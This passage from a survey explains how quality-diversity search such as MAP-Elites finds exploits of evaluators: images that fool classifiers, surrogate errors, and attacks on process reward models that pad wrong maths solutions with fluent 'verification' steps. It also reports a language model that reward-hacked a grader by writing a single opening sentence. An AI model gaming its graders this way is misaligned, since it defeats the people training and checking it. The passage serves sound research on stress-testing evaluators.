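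QDHF collects its last similarity judgments halfway through the run. If the search first finds an exploit after that, no judge compares it with other solutions, and its position in the archive depends on axes trained without it.

### Axes proposed by language models

A language model can turn a plain description into an axis of diversity. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), a language model wrote short texts and then answered questions about them, such as whether a story was a romance or horror. The probability the model gave to each answer set the story's position on the axis. Six people labelled a sample of the texts, with two people reading each one. The model agreed with a given person 73% of the time, as often as the two people agreed with each other. When both people chose the same label and it wasn't "neutral", the model agreed with them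 95% of the time.

In the main experiments people still chose the questions, and a badly chosen axis caused new problems. When the axis ran from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many stories focused on the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters. Bradley and colleagues suggest asking a language model to propose axes, possibly during the search. They tested part of this idea by starting with one axis and adding a second, chosen in advance, halfway through. The results were close to those of a search that used both axes from the start. Someone who notices an exploit mid-run could add an axis in the same way, but the search would have to find any deleted honest solutions again.

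*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026) uses GPT-4o to choose the axes of diversity for a robot arm from a task description and a list of what the simulator can measure. The model picks four moments, such as the first contact between gripper and mug, and four quantities, such as the gripper's position. Pairing each moment with each quantity gives 16 descriptors. Each descriptor has its own grid, and every new solution competes in all 16.

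Garrabé and colleagues ran each of four tasks five times and checked success with a condition that GPT-4o never saw. They then counted the cells that successful solutions filled in a grid with hand-written axes. In the mug-grasping task, a search using the 16 descriptors filled 376 cells on average, while a search on the hand-written axes themselves filled six. For opening a drawer, the figures were 334 and 113, and for turning a tap, both methods filled all 85 cells. The researchers explain that their hand-written axes described useful differences but gave a short search too little to build on. They expect those axes to overtake the descriptors in longer runs.

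An honest solution stays in the archive if it is the best in its cell in any one of the 16 grids, so a single descriptor that separates it from the exploit is enough. For the mug task, one fitness function GPT-4o proposed was the mug's average height, which a robot could raise by flinging the mug into the air. One of the 16 descriptors records whether the gripper is touching the mug at the end, which would put flung mugs and held mugs in different cells. But GPT-4o chose the descriptors before the search had produced any solutions, so, like a human designer, it had to predict which distinctions would be useful.

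### Gaming the axes

A solution can exploit flaws in the descriptor as well as in the score, because an empty cell accepts any solution. For example, if a few stock phrases led the language model to label a story "horror", the story could fill an empty horror cell and raise coverage without being frightening.

Bradley and colleagues suspected similar gaming of their quality score. Human ratings rose with the model's score over most of its range, but not between 0.995 and 1. When the team instead measured quality by similarity to a target sentence, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", the top-scoring texts came to resemble that sentence. Both cases concern the quality score, but the same models also placed the texts on the axes, so the axes can probably be gamed too.

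AURORA faces a different risk because it learns its axes from the solutions in its archive. Grillotti and Cully tried using the solutions that the autoencoder reconstructed worst as parents, assuming these were the most novel. In the hexapod task, coverage dropped significantly after 5,000 iterations. They suspect that the archive filled with outliers, which then spoiled the autoencoder's training. This is the closest documented case here of a search degrading its own axes, although it did not involve an exploit of the fitness function.

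Freezing the axes prevents that kind of drift. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) fits a two-dimensional map of text meaning once, on 1,000 reference samples per task, and never changes it. It combines the map with hand-written features, which for code include its length and the complexity of its branching. The squared distance between two solutions is 0.6 times their squared distance on the map plus 0.4 times that on the hand-written features. The full system, which also searches in a different way, covered 46.4% more than the method of Bradley and colleagues. An exploit unlike any of the reference samples could still land almost anywhere on a frozen map. The hand-written features don't have this problem, so they are better for measuring a weakness the designers already suspect.

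## Image classifiers fooled in most of a thousand classes

An archive axis is little help against exploits if the faulty evaluator also determines where each solution falls on it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) built an archive in which one neural network supplied both the cells and the fitness scores, and exploits filled most of the cells.

The network was AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes such as starfish or baseball. For any picture, AlexNet returns a confidence for each class, and the confidences add up to 100%. Each class was a cell, and a picture's fitness in that cell was AlexNet's confidence that it belonged to the class. The search mutated a randomly chosen elite, ran the result through AlexNet and made it the new elite of every class where it scored higher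 than the current elite. One picture could therefore hold several cells, unlike in standard MAP-Elites.

An elite that did not exploit the classifier would be a picture that a person could recognize as a starfish or a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues were hoping for such pictures when they produced the unrecognizable ones.

### Noise and patterns

The researchers tried two ways of encoding a picture. The direct encoding stores three numbers (hue, saturation and brightness) for each of 256 × 256 pixels, nearly 200,000 numbers in all. The numbers start out random and mutate independently, so the pictures look like television static.

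The second encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Running it on every position draws the picture. Its units apply simple functions that give the picture structure. A bell curve applied to the horizontal position makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and a sine wave applied to the vertical position repeats a motif from top to bottom. CPPNs could reasonably be expected to produce recognizable pictures, because visitors to the website Picbreeder had already bred some by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for those was often close to the name the visitor had given.

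With the direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99% or more. With CPPNs, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it classifies correctly is about the same (86.7%), so a user could not have told exploits from photographs by their scores. Hardly any of the pictures were recognizable to someone who had not been told the class.

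Nguyen and colleagues found it even easier to fool LeNet, a smaller network that correctly classifies more than 99% of real handwritten test digits. With the same search, even the direct encoding produced, for every digit from 0 to 9, static that LeNet classified as that digit with 99.99% confidence. This took fewer than 50 generations.

### Why the exploits looked different from one another

The CPPN pictures were very varied. The one for starfish had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the one for baseball had red stitching on white, and the one for remote control had a grid of buttons. Earlier work had shown that a change too small for people to notice can switch a network's label from one class to another, so the archive could have filled with 1,000 near-copies of one picture instead.

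Nguyen and colleagues explain this by noting that a classifier learns to tell classes apart, so a picture can fool it with only the features that separate one class from the other 999. These features differ between classes, and so do the exploits. Many pictures also repeated a feature. When the researchers removed some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that AlexNet was adding up local evidence without using the overall shape.

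A classifier also has to divide every possible picture among its classes, including pictures unlike anything in its training data. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be vastly larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy, so a search can find pictures that are far from any such photograph and still score highly. A model that also estimated how probable a picture is could discount these pictures, but in 2014 no such model worked well on images as complex as ImageNet's.

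Related classes shared exploits. Within one run, the elite images for three kinds of lizard looked alike, as did those for three kinds of toy dog, because the images had common ancestors and the classes share features. A second run found a different pattern for the same lizards, so each of those classes had more than one exploit.

The search did worst on cats and dogs, for which ImageNet has many classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that AlexNet was trained on more images of cats and dogs than of anything else, which may have made it harder to fool on those classes. The second is that having many similar classes makes it harder to score highly in any one of them. Confidences add up to 100%, so a picture that scores highly as a Japanese spaniel has to score low as a Blenheim spaniel, which a vaguely dog-like pattern cannot do.

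### Which images fooled a second network

A second evaluator can screen a finished archive if its faults differ from those of the first. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights, and evolved 1,000 pictures against each. The other copy gave the same top label to 64.4% of them, but both copies were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6.1%. The overlap was smaller between networks of different design. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the pictures evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet.

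The pictures that fooled both networks had patterns typical of a class for any network trained on the same photographs. The others exploited quirks of the network they had evolved against. Screening AlexNet's archive with GoogLeNet would therefore have flagged roughly four fifths of the exploits and missed the rest.

Putting the second network inside the search works less well, because a search that can query all the evaluators favors solutions that exploit the faults they share. When fitness was the average confidence of three networks with different designs, evolution still reached 90% or more in 231 classes after 4,000 generations, and the median was 65.2%.

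### Art from the same archive

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* treats the pictures as failures of the classifier. The researchers also entered some of them in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted about a third of its submissions. The pictures were shown in a museum and won an award. They were legitimate solutions for the jury, which wanted interesting images and didn't need them to resemble the objects the classifier named.

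The researchers developed this use under the name innovation engines, which pair a search for diversity with a network that recognizes and scores what is new. In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune kept the 1,000 ImageNet classes as cells and evolved solid objects. They rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the six confidences, so a pattern that worked from only one side scored badly. After 2.5 million evaluations, the better of two long runs had an average confidence above 85% in only 18.2% of the classes. The stricter test probably contributed to this low share, though solid objects are also harder to evolve than flat pictures.

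Lehman, Risi and Clune then asked 23 people to rank three renderings by their resemblance to a named class. The network had given one rendering a high confidence score for that class and another a moderate score, and the third came from a different class. People mostly ranked the renderings in the same order as the network's scores, and as a group they never put the one from the wrong class first. This is decent evidence that the score tracked resemblance, but the researchers used only classes where the search had succeeded, and people who know the class can often find its features even in a fooling image.

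Part of the score also came from the background. Photographs of fish usually include water, so the researchers let the background colour evolve along with the shape, and the network's confidence rose significantly. They later 3D-printed five of the objects and ran photographs of the prints through the network. Its first choice was right for the starfish and close for the mushroom, which it labelled a bolete (a wild mushroom), but it labelled the hammerhead shark a hammer.

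### Retraining on the fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried the obvious fix, which was to train on the exploits. They added a class for fooling images to the training set, trained a new network on it and ran the search again. This had opposite results for digits and photographs.

For digits, they began with 6,000 fooling images and added 1,000 more in each later round, until the new class made up about a quarter of the training set. Median confidence dropped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but recovered each time and was 99.15% for the fifteenth.

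For ImageNet, the researchers added 9,000 fooling images as a new class, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, and retrained the network once. Median confidence on fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while accuracy on real photographs stayed the same. They report that retraining did not prevent fooling unless the new class was larger than the others.

The researchers suspect that CPPN pictures are easier to tell from photographs than from digits, which are also simple strokes. To check what the new ImageNet network had learned, they gave it 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of CPPN pictures, whether or not they showed anything. That is fine for a classifier that will only receive photographs, but if the network were used to evaluate an archive of CPPN drawings, it would reject many recognizable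 drawings along with the exploits.

### Later classifiers and CLIP

These experiments are more than a decade old, and classifiers have become much more accurate since. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated them on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a deeper network of AlexNet's general type, and ViT-B/16 uses the transformer design also used in language models.

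With the original settings, images of static reached a median confidence of 25.89% on AlexNet, close to the 2014 figure, and 28.67% on ResNet-50. They reached 95.08% on ViT-B/16, the most modern of the three models.

Gupta and colleagues also tried a much simpler attack called SPOOF. It starts from a black picture, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time and keeps the change if the network's confidence in the target class rises. In the finished pictures, fewer than 4% of pixels had changed from black. The table gives the median confidence across all 1,000 classes, before and after the researchers retrained each network on fooling images.

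| Attack | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPPN pictures, original settings | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| The same, after retraining | 83.97% | 60.05% | 75.42% |
| Static, longer run | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| The same, after retraining | 99.72% | 2.60% | 99.95% |
| SPOOF | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |
| The same, after retraining, with three times as many attempts | 97.24% | 99.72% | 99.99% |

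Retraining worked in only one case, static on ResNet-50, and SPOOF still fooled that network. AlexNet's drop on CPPN pictures was much smaller than the fall to 11.7% in 2014, so the earlier success may have depended on how heavily the training favoured the fooling class.

CLIP, whose scores Ding and colleagues used as fitness for pictures, has the same weakness. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger (2023) produced images that each score highly for many unrelated prompts, although people find them unrecognizable or see no connection to the prompts. In an archive with one cell per prompt, one such image could take many cells.

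Some of these images are easy to detect. *FoCLIP* (2025) describes pictures optimized to raise their CLIP score while still looking normal. Converting them to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for unaltered pictures, and a detector based on that difference had an accuracy of up to 91%. The test suits an archive well because it needs no second model, but a search that included the greyscale score in its fitness would probably find pictures that pass.

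There is less evidence on the large models behind chatbots, and it concerns a different kind of image. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025) optimized images against a few open models to make the models' answers incoherent or confidently wrong. The effect carried over to GPT-5.1, whose internals they could not access.

### Surrogate-assisted illumination

Engineers have the same problem whenever they replace a slow simulator with a learned approximation, called a surrogate model. MAP-Elites may need millions of evaluations, and one accurate simulation of airflow can take minutes or hours. A surrogate makes the search practical, but the search will fill each cell with the solutions whose performance the surrogate overestimates most.

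Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018) address this in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* with their algorithm SAIL, which checks some of the elites as it runs.

1. Simulate a small set of designs spread evenly over the possible parameter values.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. For any design x, this kind of model gives a predicted fitness μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which grows with distance from the designs already simulated.
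3. Run MAP-Elites on the model alone, with fitness μ(x) + κσ(x), where κ sets how strongly the search favours uncertain designs. The result is called the acquisition map.
4. Pick elites from all over the acquisition map, simulate them, add the results to the data and refit the model.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget for simulations runs out. Then run MAP-Elites once more with μ(x) alone as fitness, which gives the final archive, the prediction map.

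In step 3, the search deliberately looks for designs that the model may be overrating. A small invented example shows what happens to them. Suppose the model predicts a fitness of 6 with an uncertainty of 1 for any design far from the data, and κ is 1. The simulator has already scored an honest design in some cell at 5. An untested design with very different parameters falls in the same cell, and its optimistic score of 6 + 1 = 7 wins. SAIL then simulates it, and its true fitness is 3. In the simplest Gaussian process, the result changes the prediction for a design at distance d in proportion to exp(−d²/2):

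| Distance from the simulated design | Predicted fitness | Uncertainty | Score in the next acquisition map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.18 | 0.80 | 4.98 |
| 2 | 5.59 | 0.99 | 6.58 |

One simulation removes the overrated design and its close relatives, because they all now score below the honest design's 5. A design at distance 2 still scores higher than the honest design, both in the acquisition map and on predicted fitness alone, so SAIL has to simulate a design near it in a later round.

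This may also be why retraining failed on digits. Each correction mostly affects similar solutions, and a 784-pixel picture leaves far more room for dissimilar ones than a wing profile with ten parameters. The digit classifier also had no measure of uncertainty to direct corrections to unfamiliar images.

Gaier and colleagues tested SAIL on wing profiles, with the height of the profile and the position of its highest point as the map's axes. After 1,000 simulations, they simulated every design in the prediction map, and 90% of the drag predictions were within 5% of the true value. This is a demanding test because elites are the designs most likely to have been selected through model error. Ordinary MAP-Elites did worse than SAIL despite using 100,000 simulations. On the best designs known for each cell, SAIL's model was about ten times as accurate as one trained on the same number of evenly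 spread designs. It was also more accurate than models trained on designs chosen by predicted fitness alone or by uncertainty alone.

They then applied SAIL to the shells of velomobiles (enclosed recumbent bicycles), using a full three-dimensional flow simulator. Most predictions were again within 5%. The 1,000 simulations took more than a day. Running 100,000, the number MAP-Elites was given for the wing profiles, would have taken over four months.

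### What the correction loop misses

SAIL corrects its model by comparing it with the simulator, so it cannot remove an exploit of the simulator. If a design triggers a bug that understates drag, the simulator gives it a high score, and the refitted model then predicts high scores for similar designs. SAIL would have led the search to Feldt's aircraft controller sooner.

The solver for the wing profiles also sometimes failed to converge on an answer, often for odd shapes it was not built to handle. Gaier and colleagues discarded those designs and tried the next ones. The model learns nothing from a discarded design, so its uncertainty about similar designs stays high and the acquisition map can keep proposing them. The researchers suggest training another model to predict which designs the solver can handle.

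The prediction map contains mostly designs that no one has simulated. A user who picks one should simulate it before building it, since even in the wing experiment one prediction in ten was off by more than 5%.

SAIL also assumes that descriptors can be obtained quickly and accurately, as *BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search* (2023) notes. This is true of a shell's volume, which can be calculated from its geometry. But a robot's foot contact is known only after a simulation, so a surrogate would have to predict the descriptor too, and a wrong prediction could put a solution in the wrong cell.

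### Card decks, mazes and Mario levels

Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2021) took on that harder case in *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*. Hearthstone is a card game in which each player brings a deck of 30 cards. Judging one deck took 200 simulated games. Fitness was the average lead in health points at the end, and the axes were the length of the game and the number of cards in hand. All three depend on play, and a neural network learned to predict them from the list of cards.

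In each round, MAP-Elites filled a temporary archive using the network's predictions. The program then played real games with every elite in it, entered the decks in a permanent archive under their real scores and descriptors, and retrained the network. An overrated deck therefore wastes 200 games and becomes a training example, but its predicted score can't keep it in the permanent archive. Zhang and colleagues expected the early rounds to produce mostly decks that exploit the network's errors and the later rounds to produce good ones.

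They compared this with a network trained once, on 10,000 random decks, and never corrected.

| Method | Cells filled | QD-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAP-Elites without a model | 14.4% | 137 |
| Neural network trained once on random decks | 21.6% | 195 |
| Linear model, retrained every round | 27.9% | 276 |
| Neural network, retrained every round | 31.9% | 339 |

A simple linear model with corrections beat a neural network without them. The benefit came from the data that the corrections produced. A network taken from the end of a completed run and frozen for use in a new search did even better than one that learned during the search.

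The number of corrections matters too. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method to create mazes and Mario levels in which a fixed computer player behaves in varied ways. The basic version tested every elite in the temporary archive, which used up the budget for mazes in six or seven rounds. Testing one elite from each block of neighbouring cells allowed about 220 rounds.

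In Mario, the basic version needed 10,000 evaluations to reach a QD-score that a search without a surrogate network reached in 5,760. The version that tested fewer elites per round, and so ran more rounds, needed about 2,800. Bhatt and colleagues checked whether the extra rounds helped only because the network trained for longer. With the same total training, the basic version's final QD-score rose from 1,306 to 1,984. The version with more rounds reached 4,067, so most of its gain came from repeatedly finding and correcting the network's errors.

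Errors in the predicted descriptors made the temporary archives look more diverse than they were. Bhatt and colleagues used the network from a finished run to fill one more archive, then tested every elite. Only 47% of the mazes and 41% of the Mario levels ended up in cells of their own. Almost none of the mazes were in the cell the network had predicted, and on average they were 54 cells away on a grid of 256 by 162. Coverage measured on the untested archive would have been more than double the real figure. When the researchers tested only one elite per block, 97% of the mazes and 94% of the levels had a cell to themselves, because elites that start far apart can miss their predicted cells without landing in the same one.

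## Whether diversity search finds more exploits than search for one optimum

A tester looking for loopholes can use the size of an exploit as the fitness, so that the finished archive catalogues the evaluator's weaknesses. Before comparing MAP-Elites with an ordinary optimizer at this task, the tester has to decide what counts as one exploit.

Suppose an essay-marking program gives extra marks for repeated sentences, and a search produces 100 essays that exploit this and differ only in how often they repeat themselves. These 100 candidates may fill five cells if the archive divides essay length into five levels. But they all use one mechanism, so a single correction to the marking program would probably stop all of them. Programs can count candidates and cells automatically, but counting mechanisms usually takes a person or a further experiment. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy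 AI* (2026) treats coverage as a measure of the range of failures only when the archive's categories correspond to different types of failure.

### Editing correct solutions into wrong ones

The most detailed count of exploits comes from *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, in which Shihab and Afrin attacked models that grade mathematical reasoning. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution. Developers use these scores to choose among several solutions or to reward a language model during training. Step scores give more detailed feedback than a single judgment of the final answer, but each step is also another opportunity to get an undeserved score.

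Shihab and Afrin started from correct solutions to school maths problems and edited them until the final answer was wrong. Let S be the score of a whole solution, from 0 to 1, x the original and x′ the edited version. The exploit gain is

gain = max(0, S(x′) − S(x)) if x has the right answer and x′ a wrong one; otherwise gain = 0

A positive gain means that the model scores the wrong solution above the correct one it came from.

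The archive had two axes, the type of edit and its size, with five levels each. An edit could replace the answer and add a confident conclusion, add "verification" steps that checked nothing, wrap the wrong answer in formal mathematical language, quietly change the final number to a nearby one, or repeat the wrong answer several times. Its size was, for example, the number of verification steps it added. For each solution, the search tried one edit of every type and then 40 mutations, each of which changed the type or moved the size by one level.

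On the open model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search attacked solutions to 107 problems. When a solution's score was the average of its step scores, the search found 44 exploits in ten of the 25 cells, with a maximum gain of 0.294. When the score was the lowest step score, the search found one exploit.

Even the count of 44 should be read with caution, because mutants of the same solution are closely related. The exploits came from 18 problems, about 17% of the total. Most of the gains were also small. The best exploit gained more than 0.05 on nine problems, more than 0.1 on four and more than 0.2 on three.

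### Why padding raises an average

Most of the elites were solutions with a wrong answer followed by fluent verification steps. Arithmetic explains why they worked. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, its step scores add up to kr. Adding m steps with an average score of u brings the total to kr + mu, spread over k + m steps. The average therefore changes by

(kr + mu)/(k + m) − r = m/(k + m) × (u − r)

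Padding raises the average whenever the added steps score higher than the existing ones do on average.

In this invented example, a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, an average of 0.8. Changing the final answer to a wrong one lowers the last step's score to 0.4 and the average to 0.7, so the grader has detected the error. The attacker then adds verification steps that score 0.95 each, which raises the average again.

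| Added steps | Average score | Exploit gain with the average | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.807 | 0.007 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 0.888 | 0.088 | 0.4 |

Three added steps are enough to make the wrong solution score higher than the correct one. The lowest score stays at 0.4 however many steps the attacker adds, because adding numbers to a list cannot raise its minimum.

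Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) had already proved the formula in *EST-PRM*. They also tested padding that added no reasoning and left the solutions' answers unchanged. The padding raised the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by more than a tenth for 47.6% of solutions.

Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of the average across steps prevents padding, but an attacker can still raise the score by rewriting that step. On harder problems from the MATH-500 collection, Shihab and Afrin found 41 exploits with the average and 19 with the minimum. The largest gain fell by a larger proportion, from 0.232 to 0.020.

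### Ten cells and one mechanism

Each type of edit has only five sizes, so the exploits in the ten cells must have come from at least two types, which might suggest that the grader had several separate weaknesses. To find out what made the exploits work, Shihab and Afrin ran the search again with five plainer edits. Three damaged the reasoning by changing an intermediate number, dropping a step or swapping the numbers in a calculation. The other two padded the solution with filler or a restatement of the goal. All five also added 2 to the final number to make the answer wrong.

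This control search found 47 exploits, all from the two padding edits. Pretending to check the answer was therefore unnecessary, since any harmless-looking text that scored well would work. Padding may also explain how the original exploits spread over ten cells. Confident conclusions, formal language and repeated answers all add text, so they can work as padding even though they count as different types in the archive.

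The number of filled cells also doesn't show how serious the exploits are. When Shihab and Afrin attacked another process reward model, from the RLHFlow project, they found 645 exploits with the average and filled all 25 cells. The largest gain was 0.005, less than one-fiftieth of the largest for the Qwen model, even though the RLHFlow model looks much worse by coverage. A user who ignored differences below 0.01 would count no exploits in the RLHFlow model.

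### Four searches with the same budget

Shihab and Afrin compared MAP-Elites with three other searches, each allowed 45 evaluations per problem. One pursued only the highest gain, one made random edits, and one tried every combination of type and size. They later repeated the comparison on 54 of the problems, measuring gains the same way for every method.

| Search | Cells with an exploit, first comparison | Cells with an exploit, repeat | Average best gain per problem, repeat |
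| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest gain only | 12% | 18% | 0.009 |
| MAP-Elites | 40% | 40% | 0.021 |
| Random edits | 48% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Every combination | 48% | 48% | 0.024 |

MAP-Elites found exploits in two to three times as many cells as the search for the highest gain. The search for the highest gain also had the lowest average gain, so it did not make up for its narrower coverage with more severe exploits. It may have converged on one type of edit before testing the others enough.

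However, random edits did as well as MAP-Elites, and trying every combination did slightly better. The grid had 25 cells, so 45 evaluations were more than enough to visit them all. Building on earlier elites helps most when good solutions are rare and the space is too large to enumerate, but this grid was small and easy to search. The comparison is good evidence against relying on a single-objective search, but it gives no reason to prefer MAP-Elites to a simple list of tests. Shihab and Afrin draw the same conclusion and value the archive mainly as an organized record of what they tested.

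### An exploit that the grid could not contain

A single-objective search found a far more serious exploit of the same Qwen model. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition problems, using the Qwen model's lowest step score as the only reward. That scoring rule had allowed just one exploit in the archive. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0, while the share of correct answers fell to zero. The language model had learned to stop after one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error for the Qwen model to penalize.

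No cell in the 5-by-5 grid could have held this exploit, because every cell contains an edited version of a complete solution, while the training run could produce any text. The range of solutions a search can produce may therefore matter more than whether it keeps an archive. The result does not show that single-objective search is better, because the training run also had a different budget.

When the grader was a Skywork model, training led to a different exploit. The language model wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning that earned rewards above 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3–4%. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics, which removed 43% of the gain in reward. Each training run had found one high-reward style, and nothing in the method encouraged a search for a second.

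The same experiments also show that failing to find an exploit proves little. Before the training runs, Tiwari and colleagues had inserted up to 100 optimized word fragments into flawed solutions. This did not raise the Qwen model's score, even on the problems used for the optimization. A tester who stopped there would have considered the model resistant to attack.

### Twenty attempts at the same two goals

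Game testing provides a clearer case of single-objective search repeating itself. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at Electronic Arts trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for a reward. Playtesters were looking for unintended ways to beat the goalie reliably.

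Twenty independent training runs produced only two strategies. Nine agents shot from the left side of the goal, and eleven used a backhand shot from the right. To find a third strategy this way, the developers would first have had to fix the goalie's weakness against those two.

The researchers then trained agents one after another and gave no reward for goals that resembled an earlier agent's, meaning the same type of shot from within two metres of that agent's average position. In ten rounds, the agents found the original two strategies and eight more. When the researchers first showed their results to the development team, six strategies matched exploits that playtesters had already found by hand. The method does not use an archive of competing elites, and the researchers did not hold computing time equal in the comparison. Even so, the ordinary method found a fifth as many strategies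 in twice as many runs.

A longer experiment of 30 rounds took 48 hours and produced 19 strategies that scored at least 10% of the time, but only three of them came from the last 11 rounds. Some of the strategies are similar, since two agents can take different shots from almost the same place. The developers have to decide whether those count as one weakness in the goalie or two. People also had to judge which strategies were exploits rather than good hockey.

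Some agents scored without shooting, which did not fit the chosen description of a goal. The program at first recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so later agents could have earned rewards for the same trick again, and Fuchs and colleagues had to correct the program. Two runs with different random starts found partly different strategies, so the absence of an exploit from a new run is weak evidence that a repair has worked.

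### Simulated cars, landers and robot arms

Testers of simulated machines usually look for situations in which a controller fails. The same three counts apply to these failures and can differ widely, although the failures are not exploits of a score.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for roads on which a simulated self-driving car would leave the track. They trained a model to predict failures and used a genetic algorithm to find roads with a high predicted risk, starting from roads where the car had already failed. In each run they tested 50 of the proposed roads. The car failed on an average of 36.8 of them, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures already on record. The other 3.8 fell into an average of 1.1 groups of similar failures.

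Sorting 3,000 freshly generated roads by the same model's predictions worked much better, leading to 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. Xu and colleagues suspect that the genetic algorithm stayed close to its starting roads because the model predicted so accurately that those roads were dangerous. They treat the groups as only a rough substitute for distinct faults.

An archive can make failures look more varied than they are. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) ran 5,000 tests each with MAP-Elites and random testing on three simulated tasks. The difference was largest in the spacecraft-landing task, where MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing, in nearly three times as many archive cells. The cells were defined by the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground.

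The failures' final states were nevertheless up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. The axes recorded the craft's first contact with the ground, but the failure came later. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places, filling many cells, and then hit the same edge of the landscape. On the other two tasks, MAP-Elites found only 30% and 12% more failures than random testing. The study included no method that searches for a single worst failure, so it doesn't show how MAP-Elites compares with one.

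Two studies compare diversity search with CMA-ES, an optimizer that samples candidates around a central point and shifts the sampling towards the better ones. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) searched for revealing situations in which a person and a robot share control. CMA-ES found high-scoring situations, but mostly in a small part of the archive. MAP-Elites covered more of the archive and had a higher QD-score for every set of axes they tried.

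Coverage and QD-score favour MAP-Elites because it is designed to fill cells with good solutions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, also counted failures without using the archive. They tested three models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Each search could change 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and the light, along with some colours, and had 3,200 trial runs. The researchers ran every scene four times and counted it only if the robot failed and succeeded at least once each, which excluded impossible scenes.

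Against two of the models, CMA-ES found about as many such scenes as the diversity search, but its scenes were less varied. The diversity search found more against π₀.₅, which rarely failed. Zhao and colleagues think that varied scenes served as stepping stones to unusual failures that CMA-ES could not reach directly. This fits the results on the 5-by-5 grid, where failures were easy to reach and random edits did as well as MAP-Elites. Diversity search seems to find more failures, not just more varied ones, mainly when failures are hard to find.

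### What coverage can guarantee

Once testers have found exploits in most of an archive's cells and repaired them, it is tempting to conclude that little can still go wrong. Shihab and Afrin worked out what such a conclusion would require. Call the largest possible exploit gain in a cell its severity. Suppose that repairs have brought a fraction ρ of the cells down to a severity of at most ε, and that no other cell has a severity above U. Then

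average severity ≤ ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × U

At most a fraction 1 − ρ of the cells can have a severity above ε. For example, if repairs bring 24 of 25 cells down to a severity of 0.02 and the last cell could have any severity up to 1, then at most 4% of the cells are worse than 0.02, and the average severity is at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 1, or about 0.06.

The worst cell may still have a severity of 1, and coverage alone can never rule this out. Shihab and Afrin prove this with an archive in which every cell is equally severe. If testers repair all the cells but one, the worst case is as bad as before. The average is useful if attacks are spread evenly over the cells, but an optimizer that exploits a grader will move toward the worst cell it can find.

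They illustrated this with an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew in advance. The maximum severity was 1. After MAP-Elites explored the grid, a simulated repair reduced the severity of every cell the search had found to 0.0167.

| Evaluations | Cells found and repaired | Severity of the worst remaining cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
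| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

At 96% coverage, the danger was 0.62. It would have been below 0.06 if it had shrunk in proportion to the unrepaired cells. Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not reduce the worst case.

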